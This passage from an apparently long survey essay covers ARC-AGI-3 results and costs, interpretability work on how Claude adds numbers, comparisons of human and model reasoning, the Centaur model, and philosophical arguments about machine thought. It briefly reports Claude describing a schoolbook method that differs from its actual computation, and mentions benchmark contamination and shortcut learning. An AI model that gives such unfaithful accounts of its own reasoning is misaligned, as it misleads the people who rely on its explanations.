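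The standard harness is still useful because it treats every company's model alike. Each adapter works with one company's system and preserves reasoning that the testers can't see. Claude Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by almost 11 points under standard conditions, but GPT-6.2 Astra has the perfect score. Anyone choosing between them would need to know which set-up resembles their own.

### Practice, cost and small grids

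Chollet designed ARC to prevent memorization, but a company can train a model on puzzles that closely resemble the test. The model can even generate the puzzles itself and train on the solutions that a program marks correct. After millions of repetitions, a test puzzle may differ only slightly from puzzles the model has already trained on.

According to the technical report, the foundation believes this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, whether on purpose or not. Its evidence is a test in which Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think received grids of plain numbers with no mention of ARC. In its reasoning, the model called 3 "green" and 6 "magenta", the colours ARC assigns to those numbers. This shows that the model was familiar with ARC material, but not how much that familiarity helped its score. OpenAI had also trained o3 on public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles before its 2024 result.

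In Chollet's formula, such practice should lower a system's measured intelligence even as its test score rises, because it raises priors and lowers generalisation difficulty. But ARC-AGI-3 counts only the actions an agent takes within the game. It cannot account for what a model saw in training, which companies rarely disclose in detail, or for the past experience of human players, some of whom have played video games for decades.

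The foundation responded by keeping 110 of the 135 games private and making them differ from the public ones, which makes it much harder to prepare for a particular game. A company can still train on thousands of invented games of the same general kind, and an outsider cannot tell from the score alone whether it has done so. GPT-6 Astra's result is therefore strong evidence that it can learn unfamiliar grid games quickly, but weaker evidence that it would learn any other new thing as quickly.

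Another objection is that action efficiency ignores the cost of the computing behind each action. GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $342 for each of the 55 games in that set. People in the human study received $115 to $140 for a session of about nine games, plus $5 for each game they solved, or at most about $21 per game. Astra used fewer moves than most of them but cost more than 15 times as much per game.

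ARC Prize's public leaderboard plots score against cost. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of systems for the earlier puzzles, found that some with similar accuracy differed in cost by more than a thousandfold. However, prices fall quickly, and longer reasoning does not always cost more. With the standard harness, Astra's run cost $48,090 at medium effort but $26,098 at maximum effort, because it needed fewer moves at maximum effort.

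Perhaps the most serious objection is that ARC is limited to small grids. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a paper on judging claims about AGI, warns that the benchmark may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle instead of general intelligence. ARC-AGI-3 partly answers this objection by requiring agents to explore and find their own goals. But unlike a real setting such as a café, every game has a definite way to win, doesn't change until the player moves, and takes most people a few minutes.

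Results outside the games support this concern. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with its adapter in the same month that Hong found its work below Epoch AI's standard for employees. Marcus called GPT-6 Astra's success on ARC impressive but no proof of AGI. The test is more informative when a system fails. People can learn these games without training, so a model that cannot learn them, as none could in March, lacks some ability that people have. Passing removes that reason for doubt but not others, such as whether a model finds the rules the designers intended.

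### The next test

ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. Faisal reports that it will target the "invention gap", with tasks that require a solver to create new ideas instead of applying known ones. Case and Danger describe its subject as open-ended innovation.

A test of original ideas will be harder to score than a game. ARC-AGI-3 can count moves because a program can detect when a level is complete, but an original idea may have no single correct form. If the designers define success precisely enough for a program to check, companies can train on similar tasks, as they could with earlier versions of ARC-AGI. If people judge the ideas, scores will depend partly on the judges. The designers also need a human baseline, and many people who can work out the rules of a small game in 20 minutes would fail to produce a new idea in that time.

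## Whether AI reaches its answers as people do

A system's score is a poor guide to where it will fail next unless one also knows how it gets its answers. Two solvers can reach the same answer to an ARC puzzle by different rules, and nobody will notice until they meet a grid where the rules give different answers. Similarly, a pupil who has memorised the answers to small sums and one who counts on her fingers can both get full marks, but their marks will differ when the numbers get larger.

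Comparing errors question by question reveals more than comparing totals. Suppose a person and a model each answer 80% of the questions correctly. If their errors are unrelated, both will be right on 64% and both wrong on 4%, so their results will match on 68%. A much higher match rate would suggest that the same things cause their errors. On a measure of this kind, image classifiers in 2020 still seemed to use very different strategies from people.

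### How a Claude model adds

Researchers can sometimes look at the process directly. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku works out 36 + 59 without writing any steps. The researchers traced "features", patterns of activity inside the network that correspond to recognisable concepts. A more technical account in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's online research series, describes two paths that run in parallel and then meet:

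1. One path estimates the size of the answer. A feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60 activates a feature for sums near 92.
2. The other path fixes the last digit. A feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 works like an entry in a memorised table, and activates a feature for sums ending in 5.
3. The two results combine. The number ending in 5 that lies closest to 92 is 95, which is the model's answer.

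When the researchers asked the model how it got 95, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens. But when they traced that conversation too, they found the same two paths behind the answer. Anthropic's explanation is that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people had written, but had to learn to do the arithmetic itself without such a guide.

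The two methods should fail on different sums. A pupil who forgets to carry gets 85 instead of 95, and makes this mistake only in sums that need carrying. If the model's size estimate were off by more than five, its answer would also be off by ten, but the error could go in either direction and occur in any sum. Someone who believed the model's explanation would look for errors only in sums that need carrying.

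The model also uses the last-digit path outside explicit sums. The same table entry was active when the model predicted the year in a citation to volume 36 of a journal, which meant adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal was founded. When the researchers replaced the entry with the one for 9 + 9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. Anthropic cautions that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation and that some of what it finds may come from the tools. IAIFI, a research institute for AI and physics, describes another account of addition, in which language models represent numbers along a helix. Position around the helix tracks features such as the last digit, and position along its axis tracks size, so the two accounts may partly describe the same thing.

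People also give false explanations for their choices, so a false explanation does not by itself make the model unlike a person. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers tended to prefer the pair furthest to the right, but none mentioned its position when asked for their reasons. In a 2005 experiment by Petter Johansson and colleagues, people chose the more attractive of two photographed faces, and the experimenters then secretly handed them the other photograph. Many did not notice the switch and explained why they had chosen a face they had rejected.

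### The rules behind right answers

*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi, Melanie Mitchell and colleagues, 2025) tested AI models on ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles in ARC's format. The puzzles are simpler than ARC's, and each is built around one idea, such as "inside and outside". The models had to give the rule behind each puzzle as well as the answer. They received each grid as numbers that stood for colours, while people in an earlier study had seen pictures. The researchers judged whether each rule was the intended one, fitted the examples in some other way, or was wrong.

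In one puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle, and one person's rule was to pick that colour. Claude Sonnet 4's rule used the numbers that stood for the colours. It listed the numbers that occur least often, sorted them in ascending order and returned the second smallest. This gave the right answer only because of which number happened to stand for which colour.

| | Correct answers | Share of correct answers with an unintended or wrong rule |
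|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | about 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | about 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | about 19% |
| People | 73.0% | about 7% |

o3 looks slightly better than people on accuracy alone, but the rules suggest that it would lose more of its correct answers than people would if the colours or the layout changed.

The true gap in the last column could be smaller. For about 19% of people's correct answers, the rule was missing or too unclear to classify. If all of those answers were based on unintended rules, the human figure would be about 26%, roughly the same as o3's. That is unlikely, but some of them probably were. Presenting problems as numbers also encourages numerical shortcuts, and nobody has tested whether people would use them if they saw numbers instead of pictures.

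A stated rule may also differ from the one a model used. Beger and colleagues found that the answer followed from the stated rule in over 90% of the cases they checked. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because different methods can give the same answer. The schoolbook method that Claude described for 36 + 59 gives 95, as does the different method it used.

In a follow-up, *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 new puzzles and tested open models on them. Each puzzle had ten test grids, more than before, which makes it easier to catch rules that work only by luck. The best model averaged 63% of grids correct, but every model got all ten right on fewer than 24% of the puzzles. If each grid were an independent 63% chance, a model would get all ten right only about 1% of the time, so the models did have dependable rules for some puzzles.

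Mondorf and colleagues also found that activity inside the models grouped puzzles mainly by the operation they required, such as recolouring or moving an object, and less by the idea the designers had in mind. The models had therefore formed general categories, though mostly different ones from the designers'. An independent annotator with a list of the 16 ideas, however, picked the intended one for 96.75% of the puzzles.

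Mitchell takes a stronger view of the difference. According to Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), she regards AI as a form of "alien intelligence" that works through non-human mechanisms, and thinks researchers lack adequate ways to measure it. She told Riley (2026), in *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human*, that language models do not yet have the world models they need to deal with novelty. She also doubts that individual people are very general, and attributes much of human generality to living among other people. At least 70% of each model's correct answers did not come with an unintended or wrong rule, so on these puzzles the models differ from people in degree, although "alien" does suit a rule that sorts colours by their code numbers.

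### Performance and competence

One result in the same study favours the models. When o3 received pictures instead of numbers, it produced the correct grid for only 29.2% of the puzzles but stated the intended rule for 40.0%, so it sometimes identified the rule but failed to apply it.

In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Chaz Firestone (2020) explains such cases with a distinction from linguistics between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does on a particular occasion. A fluent speaker who says "swimmed" by accident still knows the past tense of "swim". Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that floats without support, which suggests that they expect it to fall.

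Removing an obstacle can also provide evidence that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees may lack the vocal tract for speech, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, among people who taught him sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, which made it more likely that chimpanzees lack the ability to learn language.

Firestone recommends three ways to make comparisons fairer: put human limits on the machine, put the machine's limits on people, or give each a version of the task that suits it. The adversarial-image experiments used the first two, by blurring the networks' input and showing people each picture for a fraction of a second. The provider adapter for ARC-AGI-3 is closer to the third.

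The distinction could excuse any failure, since someone can always suggest another obstacle. It is useful only when researchers can remove the obstacle and test again. In one such test, GPT-6 Astra's score rose by 37 points when it could keep its reasoning between moves. Claude's colour-sorting rule is the opposite case, because a correct answer made the model look more competent than it was.

### Errors that people and models share

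Similar errors are better evidence of a similar process than similar successes, because there are usually many ways to be wrong. Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) looked for shared errors in logical reasoning in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*. Many people call this argument valid: all students read, and some readers write essays, so some students write essays. Far fewer do when "write essays" is replaced with "are professors". Neither argument is valid, since those readers might not be students, but the first conclusion is easier to believe.

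The researchers gave new problems of this kind to people and to models including GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2. People and models were both more accurate when the logical answer was also believable, and both tended to accept invalid arguments with believable conclusions. Problems that were harder for people also tended to be harder for the models.

The researchers also used the Wason selection task. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. To test the rule, a person must turn over the D and the 7, because a D behind the 7 would break it. Most people choose the 3 instead of the 7. They do much better when the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21 and the cards show "beer", "soda", "25" and "16". People and several of the models did better with realistic rules than with arbitrary ones.

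Many of the stronger models now resemble people less in this respect, because they reason more correctly than people do when logic conflicts with belief. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) compared models' accuracy when logic and belief agreed with their accuracy when the two conflicted. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell only from 100% to 98.6%, but Llama 3.3 70B fell from 85.3% to 53.6%, and Qwen3-Next Thinking, a reasoning model, fell from 86.3% to 58.3%.

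People and language models could also make the same errors for different reasons. McCoy and colleagues' account of probable answers would predict this bias in any system that learns from human text, because believable sentences are more common there. People may have the bias because, for example, they check an argument less carefully when they like its conclusion. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) notes that the mechanism in language models was still poorly understood.

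### Centaur

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) introduced Centaur, a model built to imitate human behaviour, in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, published in *Nature* that July. They collected 10.7 million choices made by about 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments and wrote out each person's session as text. They then trained Meta's Llama 3.1 70B further on this text, scoring only its predictions of the person's choices.

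To test it, they held back 10% of the participants and measured how much probability the model gave to what each person actually did:

loss = −(average of ln p)

Centaur's loss was 0.44, compared with 0.56 for psychologists' specialised models, each designed for one kind of experiment. This is as if Centaur gave each actual choice a probability of 64% (e^−0.44) and the specialised models 57%. Centaur did better in all but one of the experiments compared. It also predicted choices in experiments it had not trained on, including one in which magic carpets replaced the spaceships of a familiar task.

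Binz and colleagues called Centaur a step towards a unified theory of the mind. Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, object that this commits an "ascription fallacy", the inference from human-like behaviour to a human-like mechanism. Centaur was trained to match people's choices, so it would be expected to match them whatever its internal mechanism. On one well-known learning task, Da Pelo and colleagues found that other language models without Centaur's training fitted people's behaviour about as well when given a description of the task. A good fit cannot identify the mechanism if quite different systems can achieve it.

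Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, took four tasks on which Centaur had done especially well and replaced the instructions with an order to always choose J. Centaur's predictions got worse but still beat those of the specialised models on all four tasks. Liu and Ding concluded that Centaur relies on statistical cues, such as a person's tendency to repeat or alternate choices, and does not really understand the instructions.

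This conclusion goes a little too far. The text still contained the person's earlier choices, which did not follow the new instruction, so ignoring the instruction was a sensible way to predict the next choice. However, Centaur still beat the specialised models on two of the four tasks when it saw only the list of choices, which is harder to explain away.

Having Centaur make its own choices is a better test, because its input no longer includes a real person's previous choices. Binz and colleagues did this with a gambling task and reported human-like scores and exploration. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) found that Centaur behaved substantially differently from people on the same kind of task. In a card-sorting test with a hidden rule that changes, Centaur also kept following the old rule, or stopped following the current one, much more often than people do.

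Centaur also lacks some basic human limits. O'Grady (2025), in *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind. Others are skeptical*, reports critics' complaints that it can recall more digits than people can and gives superhuman reaction times. *Centaur: A model without a theory* argues that even a perfect imitation would not explain why people behave as they do. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) adds that a theory of the mind has to rule some behaviour out, whereas a system like Centaur could learn to predict almost any data with a pattern in it. Centaur can still be useful, because if it predicts people better than a psychologist's model does, the psychologist's model has missed something, and Centaur can help to find out where.

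### A child's words and a model's

The model underneath Centaur learned language from far more text than any person meets. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words. The BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train language models on more human amounts of text, sets its upper limit at 100 million words, about what a child hears by the age of 13. The ratio is:

11,000,000,000,000 / 100,000,000 = 110,000

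At the child's rate, hearing Llama's training text would take about 1.4 million years.

Genes probably give a child a brain that learns well from little data, perhaps with some of the core knowledge that Chollet and Lake describe. A newborn's brain is the product of hundreds of millions of years of selection, while a network starts with random weights, so a common objection is that comparing how many words each needs ignores evolution. But evolution cannot have supplied the words a child doesn't hear, since no child is born knowing English. The human genome is also too small to store that much experience. Its three billion letters carry two bits each, or about 750 megabytes in total, whereas the weights of Llama 3.1 70B take up about 140 gigabytes.

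Children also see, touch things and take part in conversations, which a word count leaves out. This probably helps them learn language, but sight cannot be the whole explanation, because children born blind also learn to speak well.

The child's head start makes the comparison unfair as a contest between learning methods, but it is still good evidence that children and models learn language differently. Some people treat a model's initial training as the equivalent of evolution and compare only the learning that follows. On that basis the best models look much more human, since they can learn a small grid game in as few moves as people do. But this comparison favors the models, because their initial training includes a large body of text, which evolution did not give people.

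### What thinking like a person would require

Da Pelo and colleagues place models on a scale, from those that match only a person's inputs and outputs to those that also match the mechanism. A complete match would be another human being, so anyone who asks whether AI thinks like a person has to decide which details need to match.

Current systems match people's results on a great many tasks, which is the easiest requirement to meet. They match people's errors only in some cases, and the best models match some of those errors less as they improve. They differ most from people in how much text they need to learn a language.

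The evidence about intermediate steps is more mixed than the addition example suggests. When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude for the capital of the state containing Dallas, they found a feature for Texas active between the question and the answer. When they replaced it with the feature for California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. A person would probably go through the same step. Claude also planned ahead when it wrote verse. Before starting a line that had to rhyme with "grab it", it activated "rabbit", and when the researchers suppressed that word, it wrote a line ending in "habit".

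A single model can reach one answer as a person would and another by an unfamiliar method, and its own explanation may not reveal which it used. Knowing the steps and concepts behind its answers is more useful for predicting failures than an overall verdict on whether it thinks like a person. Even if a model matched people at every step, that wouldn't settle whether it understood anything, which is the question behind John Searle's Chinese room argument.

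## Arguments that machines cannot match human thinking

Some sceptics argue that machines will never perform as well as people, others that they will never handle as wide a range of tasks, and others that they will never understand anything, however well they perform. A sound argument for one of these claims can have no bearing on the other two.

### Turing's case for judging by behaviour

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" too vague to discuss and replaced it with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden players, a person and a machine, and must identify the machine. Turing expected that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes.

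The surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had said in 1949 that no machine could equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of emotions it felt. Turing's reply amounts to this argument:

1. Nobody can observe another person's thoughts, so people credit one another with thinking because of what they say and do.
2. A machine that did as well in open-ended conversation would provide the same evidence.
3. Anyone who accepts the evidence for people should therefore accept it for the machine.

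Turing imagined an examiner questioning a machine about a sonnet it had written. When the examiner suggests changing "a summer's day" to "a winter's day", the machine answers that nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day. Turing thought that if Jefferson still denied that the machine was thinking, he would also have to doubt that other people think.

The best reply is that the evidence is not quite the same for machines as for other people. I know that I think, and other people have brains like mine, which is a reason to believe they think too and one that doesn't apply to a machine. A system trained on human writing may also produce the right words by an unfamiliar method, as Claude does when it adds numbers. Turing's test therefore measures performance, and whether it also reveals understanding is open to dispute. Turing accepted that a machine might think very differently from a person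 and fail the test.

Turing also held that it does not matter what a computer is made of. Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a computer designed in the 1830s, would have been entirely mechanical, yet with enough memory and speed it could have done whatever an electronic computer can. A digital computer is universal, meaning that with the right program it can mimic any machine that moves between definite states. If thinking also consists of moving between definite states, any suitable machine could do it. Philosophers call this kind of view functionalism.

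In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) dispute a modern version of the argument that a computer can simulate the brain. Its premises are that the brain is a physical system, that physical laws govern how it changes, and that a universal computer can simulate any such system. Landgrebe and Smith object that the last premise is a conjecture. They also point out that a simulation would have to start from the state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, which nobody can measure.

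Turing answered the point about measurement with the example of a continuous calculating machine. A digital computer can't predict exactly what such a machine will print when asked for π, but it can choose among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16 with suitable probabilities, and an interrogator would struggle to tell the two apart. Likewise, an AI system only has to give the sort of answers a person might give, not copy anyone's brain.

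Landgrebe and Smith's own argument is that human life is "non-ergodic", meaning roughly that averages over many cases do not reveal what will happen along one path. They borrow an example from economics. In each round of a gamble, a player's money is multiplied by 1.5 or 0.6, with equal chances:

Average over many players: (1.5 + 0.6) / 2 = 1.05

Typical growth for one player: √(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.95

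In one repeated gamble, the players' average wealth grows by 5% a round, yet almost every player eventually goes broke. Landgrebe and Smith argue that people and their surroundings are far less regular than this gamble, so no amount of past data can prepare a machine for what will happen next.

This is a general form of the distribution shift problem, which is real. But people also learn only from the past, and they cope. Landgrebe and Smith are materialists, so they cannot explain the difference by something non-physical in people. They add that even an exact simulation of a brain could not forecast an open environment. A brain cannot do that either, so intelligence can't require such forecasting.

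### Dreyfus on skill and relevance

Hubert Dreyfus, who also objected to Cyc's picture of knowledge, made his best-known case in the 1972 book *What Computers Can't Do*. In outline:

1. Skilled people mostly act without consulting rules. An experienced driver just sees that a child on the pavement is about to run out.
2. They can do this because they have bodies, needs and a shared way of life, which make some things in a situation matter and others not.
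3. Rules cannot replace this sense of relevance, because each rule needs another to determine when it applies.
4. A computer has nothing but facts and rules, so it cannot match human skill.

The argument is about whether machines can handle everyday situations, and so it is also about generality. Turing had considered a simpler version. A driver may have one rule for red lights and another for green, but no rule for a faulty signal that shows both. Turing agreed that nobody could write rules for every such case. But he denied that this proves people are not machines, because a person without a complete set of rules to follow can still have a body that obeys the laws of nature.

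The same distinction helps the case for neural networks. A network's arithmetic follows fixed rules, but nobody writes rules specifying what is relevant. The fourth premise, as Dreyfus meant it, therefore does not apply to learned systems, and their success on the Winograd schemas is evidence that they can learn a good deal about relevance from text.

In 1988, Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart argued that a network might need to share much of the brain's structure, and people's needs and bodies, before it generalised as people do. The shortcuts that networks learn fit this worry well. A network that diagnoses pneumonia from a metal token in the X-ray has learned to raise its training score without learning what matters to a patient. The models that advised walking to the car wash also failed to use a fact they presumably had, that the car must be there to be washed.

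These failures show that a sense of relevance is hard to learn, but not that it requires a body. If it required one, models without bodies should stay at about the same level on such problems, however much training they got. Instead they have improved a great deal, though unevenly.

### The Chinese room

John Searle's argument, from 1980, targets understanding alone. He imagined himself locked in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese, which he cannot read. By following the rules, he matches symbols to other symbols and passes out answers as good as a native speaker's. He still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. His later summary of the argument runs roughly as follows:

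1. A program only manipulates symbols according to their form.
2. Minds have thoughts with meaning.
3. Manipulating symbols by their form is not enough to produce meaning.
4. Running a program is therefore not enough to produce a mind.

According to the systems reply, the man is only one part of the system, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors. He would then be the whole system, and he still would not understand Chinese. But this assumes that he would notice any understanding the system had. The memorised program might produce understanding that he cannot access, just as he cannot access most of what his brain does.

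The scale of the task also makes the story a poor guide, because few people have reliable intuitions about what a process that large could or could not understand. A language model with 70 billion weights performs about 140 billion multiplications and additions for each token. A man doing one every second, without sleeping, would need more than 4,000 years to produce one token.

The robot reply is that the symbols would have meaning if the program controlled a robot that could see and handle things. Searle responded that the man in the room would only receive more symbols, some of them from a camera. One could say much the same of a brain cell, which receives only chemical and electrical signals. Searle believed that brains have biological powers that produce understanding, but he did not identify them.

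The main dispute is over the third premise, and neither side has proved its case. Searle grants that the room's answers are perfect, so his argument gives no reason to expect a machine to fail any test. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) sets this kind of objection aside because such objections give engineers nothing to test. That is reasonable for engineers, but whether machines understand may still matter a great deal for how people should treat them.

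### The argument from Gödel's theorem

The philosopher J. R. Lucas, in 1961, and later the physicist Roger Penrose argued that a theorem in logic shows that the mind is not a computer. A set of mathematical rules is consistent if it never proves a contradiction. The argument goes like this:

1. Suppose that some machine can prove exactly the statements of arithmetic that a human mathematician can. Call its rules F.
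2. In 1931, Kurt Gödel showed how to construct, for any such F, a sentence G that amounts to "F cannot prove G".
3. If F is consistent, it cannot prove G, so G is true.
4. The mathematician can follow this reasoning and see that G is true.
5. The mathematician can therefore do something that F cannot, which contradicts the first step. The same holds for any other machine, so the mathematician is not a machine.

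The weak point is step 4. The reasoning shows only that *if* F is consistent, then G is true, and F can prove this conditional too. To conclude that G is true, the mathematician also has to know that F is consistent. But F was supposed to match everything the mathematician can prove, so the mathematician would have to establish the consistency of their own reasoning. Gödel showed that a consistent F cannot prove its own consistency, and nobody has shown that people can establish theirs.

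There is some evidence that people cannot always tell whether a set of axioms is consistent. The logician Gottlob Frege spent years building arithmetic on axioms he thought were sound, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell showed him that they led to a contradiction. The philosopher C. H. Whiteley also replied to Lucas with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence." Everyone else can see that it is true, but Lucas cannot assert it without contradicting himself, and nobody would conclude that this makes him less intelligent.

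Turing answered the argument in 1950, before Lucas published it. He noted that people had asserted "without any sort of proof" that the human intellect has no such limits. He also pointed out that someone who finds a question one machine cannot answer has not beaten all machines at once, because another machine may be able to answer it.

*A Non-Formulable Theorem* (2026) applies similar reasoning to language models. Each round of training changes the weights and so produces a new system with its own statement that it can neither prove nor disprove. Training therefore never removes the limit. But if human reasoning also follows a finite set of rules, learning never removes the limit for people either. The argument is about performance in mathematics, but it has not identified any problem that people can solve and machines cannot.

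### Is human behaviour too hard to learn?

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, Iris van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) accept that thinking may be a form of computation. But they argue that learning to imitate it from data is intractable, meaning that the time or data required grows so fast with the size of the problem that no computer could handle realistic cases. Their argument concerns human-level performance, and they especially dispute the claim that current methods will inevitably reach it.

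In one argument, an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, has perfect data on how people behave in different situations. She may use any existing or future learning method. She only has to find, with reasonable probability, a program that picks human-like behaviour slightly more often than chance.

The proof links her task to a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. A solver receives examples, each consisting of a string of 0s and 1s and a label that is either 0 or 1. The solver also has a guarantee that one of two things is true. Either some short, fast program labels every string correctly, or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. The solver has to say which. This sounds easy, but a 2022 result by Shuichi Hirahara implies that no fast method can always do it, given standard assumptions in computer science. The proof then runs as follows:

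1. Suppose that a fast learning method, M, could solve Dr. Ingenia's problem.
2. Give M the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, treating the strings as situations and the labels as behaviour.
3. Test the program that M produces on fresh examples, repeating the process enough times to rule out bad luck.
4. If the best program beats guessing, a perfect program exists. If not, there is none.
5. M would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which is impossible, so M cannot exist.

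van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that rigorous testing would expose.

Michael Guerzhoy (2024) replies in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that the proof fails at step 2. M was supposed to learn human behaviour, but the strings in Perfect-vs-Chance can come from almost any process that a computer can run quickly, including the scrambling functions used in cryptography. M could learn very well from people and still be useless on scrambled strings. The proof works only if M has to learn from every possible source of data, and computer scientists have known since the 1980s that no fast method is likely to do that.

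Guerzhoy shows the problem with the proof by replacing "human behaviour" with "the labels of ImageNet photographs". The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would also show that networks can't learn to classify those photographs, or even to tell dark pictures from bright ones, although they can do both.

Van Rooij and colleagues needed to show that human behaviour in particular is hard to learn. That behaviour is highly structured, since people speak in grammatical sentences and move chess pieces according to the rules. To repair the proof, one might note that people can carry out complicated procedures, such as encrypting a message by hand, but Guerzhoy points out that they usually do this on paper, and that data including their written steps might be much easier to learn from.

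Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, adds that a physical process on Earth has already produced creatures that speak. If producing them were intractable, our existence would be almost impossibly lucky. This argument is suggestive but not decisive, because evolution had billions of years and did not work by imitating samples of human behaviour. Guerzhoy's first reply is enough to defeat the proof, though it does not show that human behaviour is learnable, and he doesn't claim it does.

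### New hypotheses and ill-defined problems

Erik Larson, who worked on language software and founded two AI companies, argues in his book *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* that machines lack a whole kind of reasoning. As Tech Monitor describes it, the argument is:

1. Computers can deduce consequences from rules, and they can generalise from examples.
2. Discovery and common sense also need abduction, a leap from what someone observes to a possible explanation.
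3. Nobody knows how to give a machine abduction, so existing methods will not produce general intelligence.

Larson's example is Copernicus, who proposed that the Earth goes round the Sun after astronomers had assumed the opposite for centuries. More data interpreted through the old model would not have led them to the new one.

The best reply is that a machine can make such leaps by proposing many explanations and testing them. The leading systems for ARC puzzles do this by writing programs that might explain a few pairs of grids. In ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra had to work out the rules of unfamiliar games from the results of its actions, which is abduction on a small scale. Larson could answer that the games use a few simple ideas, whereas Copernicus had to overturn a picture of the universe. But that answer would concede that machines can make small leaps, and so would be a weaker claim than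 that they cannot leap at all.

Herbert Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, makes a related claim about "insight problems", which become easy once the solver sees them in a new way. One example asks whether 31 dominoes, each covering two squares, can cover the 62 squares left on a chessboard after two opposite corners are removed. Someone could try millions of arrangements, or could notice that each domino covers one square of each colour. Opposite corners have the same colour, so removing them leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other, and the dominoes cannot cover them all. The same reasoning applies to a larger board with the same defect.

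In *AI Is No Match for the Quirks of Human Intelligence*, Roitblat explains why insight problems should be hard for machines. Most machine learning depends on measuring whether each step brings the system closer to the goal, but an insight problem may show no sign of progress until it is almost solved. In 2025 he wrote that language models could repeat published insights but could not solve insight problems with no known answer.

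In 2026, AI systems disproved that claim for mathematics by settling many open problems. They settled one with a counterexample that the mathematician Terence Tao thought brute force was highly unlikely to find.

Roitblat's claim about ill-defined problems has held up better. Many ordinary problems lack the precise statement and clear standard of success that an open problem in mathematics has. To protect Venice from flooding, for example, someone has to decide whether to raise the city, build barriers or cut carbon emissions, and may never be sure which was best. Roitblat argues that people frame such problems for AI systems and supply their training data, design and goals, leaving the machine only to adjust its weights.

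AI systems have begun to do some of the framing. *Guiding AI Agents to Generate Conjectures by Encoding How Theorems Build on One Another* (2026) describes agents that propose new mathematical statements. Under its review instructions, a conjecture fails if it is false, already known or routine. People wrote those standards, however, so the example partly supports Roitblat. So does METR's finding in November that none of the new AI tests that models designed were useful.

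People also depend on language, teachers and problems that others give them, so outside help cannot by itself rule out general intelligence. Roitblat disputes that current systems have general intelligence, but he allows that machines may achieve it after further inventions.

### Is human intelligence general?

Yann LeCun thinks the comparison is mistaken. In a podcast interview in late 2025, reported in The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he said that human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to us. He gave the example of chess, which he said people play badly because they cannot hold enough possible moves in memory. Goldfeder and colleagues, who include LeCun, argue that even Magnus Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards, and that evolution fitted people for a small set of tasks that mattered for survival.

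Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, which would do well in every possible environment. He accepted that any finite system must specialise to some extent, but argued that brains and large AI models can in principle learn anything computable if they have enough time, memory and data. He also found it remarkable that humans, who evolved to hunt and gather, had invented chess.

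#### The no-free-lunch theorem

Both sides cite a theorem that David Wolpert proved for learning in 1996 and, with William Macready, for search in 1997. Under this theorem, all methods do equally well on average on unseen cases if every possible problem is equally likely.

Suppose, for example, that a hidden rule labels each of four objects "yes" or "no". There are 2⁴ = 16 possible rules. A learner sees that three of the objects are labelled "yes" and has to predict the label of the fourth. Only two of the 16 rules fit, one with "yes" for the last object and one with "no". If all the rules are equally likely, either prediction has a 50% chance of being right, so a learner that expects the pattern to continue does no better on average than one that guesses.

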